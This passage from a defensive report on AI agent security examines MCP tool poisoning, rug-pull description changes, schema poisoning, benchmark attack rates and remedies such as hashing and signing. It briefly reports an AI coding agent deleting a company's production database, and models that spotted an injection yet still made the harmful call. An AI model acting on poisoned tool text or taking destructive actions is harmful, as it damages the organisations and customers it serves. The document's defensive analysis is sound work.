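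The same could happen if the support agent passed a customer's words to the accounts agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL that sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

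The improvement from 0.2% to zero may matter more than its size suggests, because a benchmark average isn't a good guide to what a determined attacker could do. Someone who knew about the gap between agents could aim for it every time. The extension reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. One of the researchers helped develop the original CaMeL and works for an AI security company, so an independent test would be useful.

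Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any policies on data. Their results therefore measure whether an attacker could change the agents' sequence of actions, but don't show whether CaMeL would have stopped a false amount in a legitimate refund. The results also can't be compared directly with Progent's, because the benchmark and models were different.

### The delay

A fixed rule such as "no more than 200 dollars" takes very little time to evaluate. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a fuller check, covering the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of the arguments, may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds per call, the checks would add 20 seconds to a session of 100 calls. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice one such check, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls could slow down noticeably. Progent's rule matching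 is simple, but a model also has to assess after each tool result whether the rules should change, which adds time.

One remedy is to run the full check only on risky calls, which works for the shop because refunds are easy to identify. It is less safe where harm comes from a sequence of calls, since reading a file may look low-risk until the agent sends an email. Surapani and colleagues also warn that an attacker could overload the slower check by causing many borderline calls.

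### Two failures outside the laboratory

In 2026, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. The downstream system, in this case the database host, was probably the best place to stop this. If the host had delayed every deletion by a day, or required confirmation through a channel the agent couldn't use, the data would have survived whatever the agent intended. A credential without the right to delete would also have worked, if the agent couldn't find a more powerful one. A runtime check would have had to detect the deletion. It might have caught a call to a tool named `delete_database`, but could have missed the same request inside a script.

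In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens for Drift, a sales chat service, and used them to take data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. The attackers sent the requests themselves, so a better model or a stricter runtime would have made no difference. The credential issuer could have limited the damage by issuing tokens that expired quickly, covered less data or required a cryptographic key that the attackers didn't have. Salesforce, as the downstream system, could also have refused requests from unfamiliar machines or unusually large downloads. These are inferences about where a check could have worked, and neither case shows how reliable it would have been.

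## How can a tool's description or schema mislead an agent?

The model reads every available tool's metadata before choosing one, so misleading text in a tool's metadata can affect what an agent does even if the agent never calls that tool. Nearly all of this text comes from the tool server, and MCP cannot confirm that it is true. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models with malicious tool text in July 2026. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 49.7% across models.

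### What the agent learns from each field

Suppose the shop gets its refund tool from an outside supplier. In March, the shop reviewed and approved this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refunds a customer for an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
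        "description": "Amount owed to the customer, in dollars",
        "maximum": 200
      }
    },
    "required": ["order", "amount"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The model uses the main description to decide whether an email calls for a refund, and the parameter descriptions to work out which order number and amount to write. It can't inspect the tool's code while it plans (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*), so it has to rely on the description being accurate.

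| Field | What the agent or its runtime infers | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Which function to call, and roughly what it does | The tool server |
| Description | When to use the tool and what will happen | The tool server |
| Parameter descriptions | What each argument means and where to find its value | The tool server |
| Output schema | What the result will look like | The tool server, though a program can compare the result's structure with it |
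| Behaviour labels | Whether to ask a person first, and whether a retry is safe | The tool server |
| Version | Whether this is the software the shop reviewed | The tool server, if it reports a version |
| Publisher | Who is responsible for the tool | Nobody, unless the shop checks outside MCP |

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lists no version or publisher field for tools. A server can report its own name and version with each result, but the protocol's documentation for Python developers calls this information "self-reported and unverified" and restricts it to display, logging and debugging.

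A certificate confirms that the runtime has reached the right internet address, and OAuth confirms that the user may use the server. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), neither shows whether the organization has permitted that server to supply tools.

MCP's four behaviour labels matter more to the runtime than to the model. They cover whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a label is missing, MCP defaults to the riskier answer. A runtime can skip its confirmation step for a tool labelled read-only, so a false label could let a payment go through without human approval.

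The Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Clients must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted if somebody has installed it.

Many tools give the model little information beyond their basic function. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the metadata of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub. Every tool had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 325 had behaviour labels and 234 had an output schema. About 65% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned a security restriction or warned against misuse.

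The MCP specification says users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it. But the shop's staff would normally learn this from the same description the model reads.

The makers of agent software mostly leave it to others to check tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate check on descriptions in any of the 12 set-ups they tested. They filed five reports with four organizations, which rejected them all. LangChain, whose framework was the most widely used in the study, replied that its library is meant to pass on MCP information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.

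### Descriptions that contain instructions

A tool's description can instruct the agent as well as describe the tool. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) defines this as tool poisoning, a form of indirect prompt injection that places malicious instructions in tool metadata. These instructions may lead the agent to choose the wrong tool, change an argument or send data to an attacker.

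For instance, the refund tool's description could include a false rule about how much to refund. The model would read this rule alongside the shop's own instructions, before any customer writes in. An email filter wouldn't catch the rule because it isn't in an email.

An agent that resists instructions hidden in emails may still follow those hidden in a tool description, and vice versa. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took attack texts written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions. On one small model, Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. The paper suggests that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text the model has, whereas a description is one of many and needs to be connected to something the agent is about to do. A supplier's good score on a test with malicious emails is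 therefore weak evidence that its agent resists poisoned descriptions.

An attacker can also put the instruction outside the tool's main description. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, an attack based on behaviour labels succeeded 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.2% for their main group of attacks through descriptions. An attack written in invisible characters never worked. The label and invisible-character results each come from a single attack scenario, so they are limited evidence about such attacks in general. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has also allowed any standard JSON Schema keyword in input and output schemas, so reviewers have more places to check.

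### Descriptions that change after approval

An attacker gets into the supplier's server and adds a sentence to the refund tool's description. The sentence presents the maximum refund as the standard payment for every complaint. A customer is owed 40 dollars for a late parcel, but the agent reads the altered description and requests 200.

| What the check examines | A call in March | The call in June |
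|---|---|---|
| The server's address and certificate | The supplier's server | The same server |
| The agent's token | Valid for refunds | Valid for refunds |
| The tool's name | `refund` | `refund` |
| The arguments | 40 dollars, which fits the schema | 200 dollars, which fits the schema |
| The shop's limit | Within 200 dollars | Within 200 dollars |

The June call passes every check because an MCP call contains the tool's name and arguments but not the description that led the model to write them. The access check confirms that this agent may refund 200 dollars with this tool, but not that the agent is using the tool on the terms the shop approved in March.

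The limit still reduces the damage, since the shop loses 160 dollars on this complaint instead of 1,860. But the supplier's server also provides the schema, so the attacker could raise the maximum from 200 to 2,000. A runtime that validates arguments against the latest schema would then accept a refund of 1,900 dollars. A rule in the shop's own gateway or a cap in the payment system would still block it, because the supplier can't edit either one.

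*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a similar hypothetical case in which a security team approves a server and, weeks later, an attacker alters the description of its file-reading tool to steal login keys. The scenario relies on a real gap in MCP, which has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool is unchanged since its approval. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* explains that an organization that admits a server also admits whatever the server later adds to its tool list.

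The Model Context Protocol specification says that a server offering change notices should send one when its list of tools changes, but an attacker who controls the server can withhold it. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem, the developers of MCP's software kit replied that the host is meant to protect against it by reviewing tool calls. For the June refund, a reviewer would have to notice that the customer was owed 40 dollars. If the screen showed only the order number, the 200 dollars and the limit, the request would look normal.

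### Tool text that affects another tool

An agent can misuse the refund tool even if the tool's description hasn't changed since the shop approved it. Suppose the shop also installs another company's parcel-tracking tool, and that tool's description includes a false rule about refund amounts. The runtime gives the model both descriptions together, so the false rule may change how the agent fills in a refund request.

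The shop's access controls on the tracking tool don't help, even if they are strict. The tracking tool has no permission to make payments and doesn't need any. The agent may never call it, so the gateway has no tracking request to refuse. The refund goes through the legitimate tool with a valid token, and the payment log doesn't mention the tracking tool.

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark around this kind of attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent attempted the harmful action with a legitimate tool and did not run the poisoned one. The most effective attacks changed an argument in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent add an unrelated call during ordinary work succeeded 26.7% of the time. A changed argument, such as the wrong amount in a refund, is probably harder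 for the model to recognize as wrong because the call itself is expected.

Two tools can also have the same name. In 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios, the malicious server offered a tool named after a legitimate one. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks, rejects duplicate names, which blocked those attacks without examining any description. For five other frameworks, the researchers wrote connecting code that kept the malicious definition, because the frameworks' adapters would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the two. If the shop has two tools named `refund`, it should find out which one its runtime would use.

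### Honest descriptions that omit a side effect

A tool's description can also mislead an agent when no attacker is involved. For example, the description of a refund tool might list only the refund, even though the tool also closes the order after each payment, which recalls any parcel still on its way. An agent that refunds a customer 40 dollars to apologize for a late delivery would then recall the parcel without knowing it.

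Shi, Zhang and colleagues looked for mismatches between descriptions and code in 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python. Their program gathered each tool's description and code, and a language model compared the two. The model flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

Most of the mismatches between description and code concerned the tool's main function. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code did. Undeclared side effects accounted for 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 470 tools. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but it placed the order directly. An organization that relied on that description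 might leave out its own approval step.

The count is probably somewhat low. The researchers checked 400 of the program's verdicts by hand, 200 for tools it had passed and 200 for tools it had flagged. Five of the passed tools had a mismatch, and eight of the flagged tools did not. If the same rates held across the survey, the program missed around 380 mismatches and wrongly flagged about 75 tools, though five cases are a small basis for an estimate. The survey didn't establish why the mismatches arose. Some may be deliberate, but outdated documentation would produce the same result.

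An attacker can exploit the same gap. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) used malicious versions of eight open-source tools that kept their original descriptions and still did their advertised jobs. If an attacker changed the code of the supplier's refund tool in this way, the shop could compare the March and June descriptions word for word and find no difference.

### How often the attacks work

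In 2025, MCPTox provided the first large set of measurements of these attacks. Wang and colleagues used language models to help write 1,348 test cases based on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, then ran the cases on 20 model configurations. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time with OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but it refused outright in less than 3% of cases.

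More capable models were often easier to mislead. Turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. The researchers attribute this to more capable models being better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

Wang and colleagues recorded the call the model wrote but didn't run it. Shaikh and Montaruli went further by connecting each agent to two working tool servers, one legitimate and one malicious, and placing a secret in a file the agent could read. They combined 18 models with 11 agent frameworks and one direct connection to a model, and ran 45 attack scenarios on each pairing. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a call containing the secret or the attacker's address, read the planted file, or contacted the attacker's test server.

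| Model | Attack success in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The model mattered far more than the framework. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The newest Claude models did much better than the previous generation, so the 2025 finding that capable models are easier to mislead no longer holds for that family. But newer models aren't always safer, since Mistral Large 3 was misled about twice as often as Mistral Large 2.

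In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the text was a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. A monitor that counted such warnings as refusals would have missed all four.

The attacker's server received the secret in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, and a request without the secret in another 487. Most of the other attacks sent a call to a tool on the malicious server, which the researchers had built only to record the call, so these attacks could still have been harmful outside the test.

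### What the tests imply for deployed agents

DeepSeek-R1 was misled 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 study. The attack texts, the software around the model and the definition of success all differed, so the lower rate isn't evidence of progress. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how well each model did its ordinary work, so a low rate could mean that a model resisted the attacks or that it rarely managed to use the tools. The evidence of resistance is better for Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description.

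Both studies start with a malicious tool already connected to the agent. Their success rates therefore don't measure the chance that a deployed agent will be attacked, which also depends on how often organizations install such tools. The surveys of public servers don't measure how often that happens, because they counted missing fields and inaccurate descriptions rather than deliberate instructions.

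The shop might do better than the tests suggest if it has safeguards the test agents lacked, such as network rules that block an attacker's server. But those rules wouldn't stop an inflated refund to a real customer.

It might also do worse, because the July scenarios used published techniques and the same texts for every model. Shaikh and Montaruli note that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. A real attacker could write a new one and test it on the shop's model before altering the description.

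Most of the successful attacks were repeatable, which adds to the risk. The researchers ran the whole test twice, and 635 of the 9,720 combinations gave a different result the second time, so at least 1,478 of the 2,113 successful attacks must have worked both times. An attacker who finds one text that works can keep using it, because the shop's agent will read it in every session until somebody notices.

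Neither study tested refunds. The July scenarios mainly measured file theft. The closest match to an inflated payment is MCPTox's 46.7% success rate for changed arguments, which was measured on models that are now old. The shop could get a more relevant figure by altering the refund tool's description in a test system, sending its agent a few hundred past complaints, and comparing the refund amounts it requests with those under the March description.

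## Which parts of tool metadata do the frameworks leave uncovered?

The frameworks cover a tool's origin better than the accuracy of its description. Several recommend approved lists, signed software or checks for changes. But even the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which treats tool definitions as a danger in their own right, has no rule linking a tool call to the description the model had read when it wrote the call. It also doesn't recommend running a tool to compare its behavior with its description.

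### OWASP, MCP and the inventory

OWASP covers tool metadata in two lists. ASI04, the supply-chain entry in the agentic list, covers the tools, models and prompts that an agent takes from outside. Its advice includes signing tool definitions and pinning tools by content hash, so that later changes are visible. The MCP Top 10 has an entry on tool poisoning. Podala Narasimha credits OWASP's MCP guidance with identifying the "rug pull", in which a server is approved with harmless metadata and later replaces it. The June change to the refund tool's description, which led the agent to request $200 when the customer was owed $40, is a rug pull.

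MCP's two metadata rules, on untrusted behaviour labels and change notices, both leave work to the organisation using the tools. It needs its own test for which servers' labels to trust. Even an accurate change notice only prompts the client to fetch the tool list again, so someone still has to compare the new text with the old.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page promises visibility into what an agent is and what it can access, and the standard's inventory layer lists the tools. The inventory would reveal the June change only if the refund tool's entry included the tool's description or a fingerprint of it. An entry with only a name and a version number would look the same in March and in June.

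Microsoft's specification has a more promising place for the check, the `pre_model_call` point, where the policy engine receives tool definitions before they reach the model. An organization could write a rule there that rejects any definition it hasn't approved, so the model would never receive an altered one.

### The Five Eyes agencies on persuasive descriptions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that misleading descriptions make agents choose tools unreliably, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They therefore recommend writing all descriptions in a consistent format without persuasive language. They also warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate tool or a similar one.

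If two suppliers offer refund tools and one describes its own as the best and safest option, plain wording makes the choice fairer by removing the praise. It does much less about the June change, because a sentence that gives 200 dollars as the standard payment for a complaint isn't persuasive in tone and would easily fit a standard format.

The agencies also ask organizations to keep a trusted registry of third-party components and to confirm that each component comes from a trusted source and is up to date before using it. For buying agent systems, they point to guidance on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. These measures cover the supplier and the version. An SBOM would show which software libraries the refund tool uses, but a buyer wouldn't normally expect it to list the sentences the tool sends to a model.

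### The coalition's threats and its controls

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts nearly forty threats to MCP systems into twelve categories and classes seven of them as specific to MCP. These include tool poisoning and full schema poisoning. In full schema poisoning, an attacker changes the structure of a tool's definition by adding hidden parameters, altering return types or setting malicious default values.

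For example, an attacker could add a text parameter named `case_notes` to the refund tool. The agent might fill it with the customer's email and address, and the tool server would receive both. The refund would still be 40 dollars, so it would pass a check on the amount.

The coalition's sixth category, missing integrity controls, describes the problem exactly. It includes the absence of any cryptographic check on tool definitions, and the coalition warns that attackers can then modify definitions after deployment without detection. But most of the controls it recommends protect something else:

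- signatures and SBOMs for the server's code
- hash checks on software packages
- an allow list of approved servers, each with a documented security review
- hardware-protected environments in which a server can prove what code it is running

These controls work best when the shop runs the supplier's server on its own machines. The descriptions may then be part of the signed package, in which case altering them would invalidate the signature. If the supplier hosts the server, the shop receives no package, only the text that the server sends. Proof of which code the server runs helps here, but a server can load its descriptions from a database, where an attacker can edit them without changing the code.

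Two of the coalition's recommendations cover the text of tool definitions. Tool developers can add signatures or similar checks to protect a tool from end to end, though this is optional and depends on the supplier. The agent's safeguards should also treat tool definitions as untrusted input and use filters that look for prompt injection. Of these measures, only the filters examine the content of the definitions.

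The Coalition for Secure AI's other paper, on agent identity, contains no rule on tool descriptions. Its signed manifests cover the agent's code and model. For MCP, the coalition refers readers to its MCP paper.

### Do NIST's existing controls reach metadata?

SP 800-53 predates MCP, so a reader has to work out whether its controls apply to a tool's description. Four of them could plausibly apply.

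| Control | What it requires | What a reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Detect unauthorized changes to chosen software, firmware and information, and respond | A tool definition is information, and a change by the supplier can be unauthorized |
| CM-14, signed components | Block the installation of chosen software and firmware unless it has an approved signature | Text from a remote server is an installed component |
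| SR-4, provenance | Document, monitor and maintain the origin of chosen systems, components and associated data | A definition is associated data |
| SI-10, input validation | Check that chosen inputs are valid | A description is an input to the system, and somebody can define a valid one |

SI-7 fits best because it covers information as well as software. The shop would have to state in writing that any change since its March review is unauthorized until someone approves it, even if the supplier made the change deliberately. SI-7 would then support a hash check on the refund tool's definition.

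CM-14 fits worst because the shop installs nothing when it connects to a hosted tool, which leaves no installation to block. SR-4 would give the shop a record that the definition came from its supplier. That record would still be accurate in June, because the attacker changed the text on the supplier's own server.

SI-10 works better for a tool call's arguments than for the tool's description. A program can check that an amount is a number below 200, but a false sentence about refunds can still pass a format check because it is valid English. One enhancement to SI-10 restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The shop could use it to reject a tool definition with an unexpected parameter, such as `case_notes`.

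All four controls leave it to the organization to specify which items to protect, so they cover tool definitions only if the organization lists them. An overlay could list them for everyone, but NIST had not published a draft overlay for agents when it updated the project page in October 2026. Until an overlay does so, an auditor could find that an organization meets SI-7 even though nobody there has considered tool descriptions.

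### Metadata fields at four moments

The next table sets the fields of a tool's metadata against four moments: when the tool is admitted, when the model receives its definition, when the agent calls it, and when something changes later. The table omits ASI04 because signing and pinning apply to the whole definition, so they add protection to every field at admission and after a later change. It also omits SP 800-53 because that framework applies to metadata only by inference.

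"None found" means that neither of the coalition's two papers has a rule for that field at that moment. Other frameworks may have one.

| Field | Admission | Listing to the model | The call | A later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Australian Signals Directorate: approved tools | Coalition for Secure AI: untrusted input | MCP: name repeated in the headers | MCP: change notice |
| Description | Australian Signals Directorate: no persuasive language | Coalition for Secure AI: filters for injection | None found | MCP: change notice |
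| Input schema | Coalition for Secure AI: optional signature | Coalition for Secure AI: untrusted input | MCP: server validates the arguments | MCP: change notice |
| Output schema | Coalition for Secure AI: optional signature | Coalition for Secure AI: untrusted input | MCP: client should validate the result | MCP: change notice |
| Behaviour labels | Coalition for Secure AI: optional signature | MCP: untrusted unless the server is trusted | None found | MCP: change notice |
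| Version | Australian Signals Directorate: approved versions | Agent Control Standard: session inventory | Coalition for Secure AI: proof of the server's code | Australian Signals Directorate: regular verification |
| Publisher | Australian Signals Directorate: trusted sources | Coalition for Secure AI: authenticated server discovery | MCP: tool's origin visible to the user | Coalition for Secure AI: repeat reviews |

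Only two cells in the table are empty, but many of the entries are weak. Five fields depend on a change notice that a compromised server can withhold. Both empty cells are for the moment of the call, when the checks examine the arguments but not the text that led the model to choose them.

The gap for behaviour labels is easier to work around. The coalition recommends client settings that keep the confirmation prompt on and that ordinary users can't change. If the runtime requires confirmation regardless of the label, a false "read-only" label can't turn the prompt off, but staff then have more prompts to read.

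The coalition recommends logging the tool, its parameters and the prompt that led to the call. To cover the description, the shop could also log a fingerprint of the tool's definition with each call. An investigator who found a run of 200-dollar refunds could then see that they began when the description changed.

### Pinning a definition to its hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different one. If *m*₀ is the definition the shop approved in March and *m*ₜ is the definition the server sends today, the gateway lets the tool through only when

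H(*m*ₜ) = H(*m*₀)

The hash has to cover the entire definition. If it covered only the main description, an attacker could raise the maximum refund in the schema from 200 to 2,000 without changing the hash. The gateway also has to put the definition into a fixed form before hashing it. The order of fields in a JSON object doesn't affect its meaning but would affect the hash, so a server that listed `amount` before `order` could otherwise cause a false alarm.

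The comparison has to happen before the model reads the list, since a poisoned description can affect an agent that never calls the tool. It should also use the list that the agent is about to receive, because if the shop only scans the server nightly from another machine, an attacker could send the March text to the scanner and the June text to the agent.

When the hashes differ, the simplest response is to withhold the tool until someone reviews it, but this stops refunds even when the supplier has only corrected a spelling mistake. If reviews are needed every week, reviewers may start approving changes without reading them. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that users do this with tool calls. Showing reviewers the old and new text with the differences marked would make the review quicker and more useful.

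Another option is to store the March definition in the gateway and always give the model that copy. The altered sentence then never reaches the agent, and refunds continue. But if the supplier really has changed what the tool does, the model will work from an outdated description.

A hash shows that the text hasn't changed since the review, but not that it was accurate. If the refund tool also closes the order and recalls the parcel, and the March description leaves this out, the incomplete description will pass the gateway's check every day.

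### An untested gateway design

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 design is for agents that manage computer clusters with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its gateway records a hash of each tool's metadata at approval and rejects or quarantines a server whose metadata changes. Tool servers come only from an internal registry, as signed software images, and the registry rejects tools whose names are identical or confusingly similar.

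In one of his walkthroughs, a server approved months earlier changes a tool's description to tell the agent to read a secret and include it in a parameter of the server's own tool. The gateway detects the new hash and quarantines the server. If the gateway failed to do so, two other controls would still hinder the attack. No tool returns secrets to the agent, and network rules keep the server from contacting arbitrary outside addresses.

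The walkthrough is an argument rather than an experiment. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates, delays or costs, and leaves the tests to future work. The paper therefore doesn't show how often legitimate updates would trigger a quarantine or how long a review would take.

His own comparison of threats and controls also shows that fewer layers provide a main defence against bad tools than against some other attacks. The design has main defences in more than one layer against a hijacked agent or a stolen secret, but only the gateway is a main defence against attacks through the tool supply chain, with the other layers in support. The two extra barriers in the walkthrough protect secrets, so they wouldn't help against a tool description that inflates refunds.

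The design distrusts tool metadata from servers outside the approved registry. Metadata inside the registry therefore depends on how good the original review was.

### Signatures and registries

A signature lets the shop confirm who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. It handles routine updates better than a hash, because the supplier can sign a new version and the shop's software can accept it without a review. The lack of review is also a weakness, because the shop accepts whatever the supplier signs.

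Whether signing would stop the June attack depends on where the supplier keeps its signing key. If the key is on a separate machine, the attacker can edit the description but can't sign it, and the shop's software refuses it. If the key is on the server that the attacker broke into, the altered description arrives with a valid signature. An attacker without the key might also send an old signed definition that the supplier has since corrected, so the shop should refuse versions older than the one it already has.

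The shop can combine the two methods by accepting a new definition only if the supplier has signed it and someone at the shop has approved its hash. An attacker would then have to obtain the supplier's signing key and also get a malicious definition past the reviewer.

A curated registry moves the decision to the people who maintain it. It works well against squatting, because the agent can't find a tool that nobody has registered. Whether it catches false descriptions depends on what the reviewers examine. If they read only the description, they have the same information as the model. A registry that approves servers instead of individual tools also lets in any tool an approved server adds later, which the Coalition for Secure AI lists as a threat.

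### Testing what a tool does

ToolGuardian, which Ravindran and Deochake published in July 2026, treats a tool's description as a claim to be tested. It collects evidence at four levels, each more expensive than the one before:

1. what the description and documentation claim
2. which requests the running tool makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection
3. what the tool does in a trial run with imitation services
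4. what its source code could do, including parts that the trial didn't reach

The system turns this evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool sends data over the network", and records any mismatch between the tool's description and its observed behaviour. It then applies logical rules to decide whether to reject the tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and an auditor can read the rules.

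Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on eight benign tools and eight malicious ones whose descriptions showed no sign of malice. The table shows how many of each the rules rejected as the evidence increased.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Plus system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
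| Plus trial run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

When the rules used only tool descriptions, they rejected as many good tools as bad ones, which is no better than chance. Most of the improvement came from watching the tools run. Checking the source code exposed one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two useful ones, including a terminal controller, which legitimately needs to start programs and run code.

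With 16 tools, the gap between 88% and 81% is a single tool, so the test is too small to show whether reading the source code helps. The rules would also be less practical to use than the 88% result suggests. At that level, they placed restrictions on all eight benign tools, including a weather lookup, and admitted the two remaining malicious tools with a restriction or a warning. They didn't admit any benign tool freely at any level.

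A language model, gpt-oss-120b, also judged the tools from the same facts. With descriptions alone, it rejected none of them but warned about five of the malicious ones. With the trial-run evidence, it matched the rules at 88%. This suggests that the evidence matters more than the method of judging it, at least on this set.

A second stage checks individual calls while the agent works. It made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, including some where two tools that are harmless on their own did damage together, such as a database query followed by an update to an outside project board. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, and they accept that the results show the rules work as intended, not that they would cover real use. When they removed the combination rules from a simpler version of the system, it wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios.

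The shop could use only part of this method on a hosted refund tool, because it can't watch the supplier's machine or read the supplier's code. It could still make a trial refund in a test system and check what happened to the order, but what it finds would depend on which refund it tries. A refund on a parcel that has already arrived won't reveal that the tool recalls parcels in transit, and a 40-dollar refund won't reveal a problem that occurs only above 100 dollars.

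Trial runs would also fail to detect the June attack. The altered description changes what the agent asks for, but the tool still refunds exactly the amount in the call, so a trial refund of 40 dollars would still pay 40 dollars.

### Four ways metadata can mislead

The remedies fail in different cases, so the shop's choice depends on which cases worry it most. The entries are inferences from how each remedy works, except the last cell in the final column, which ToolGuardian's results support.

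| Case | Hash at approval | Supplier's signature | Registry review | Trial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the text after approval | Catches it | Catches it if the attacker lacks the key | Misses it until the next review | Probably misses it |
| The text contained a harmful instruction from the start | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer recognizes it | Probably misses it |
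| The text omitted a side effect from the start | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer tests the tool | Catches it if the test triggers it |
| The code changes and the text doesn't | Misses it | Misses it, unless the signature covers the code | Misses it until the next review | Often catches it, if the shop repeats the test |

A hash can reveal changes to a tool's text, and a repeated trial run can reveal changes in its behaviour. Neither helps with an instruction that was already in the description when the shop approved it. A reviewer or an injection filter has to notice that instruction, and the classifiers tested alongside Progent missed many attacks while raising many false alarms. The reviewer's best chance is to check whether each sentence describes the tool or tells the agent how to behave, and to send back any definition that contains instructions to the agent.
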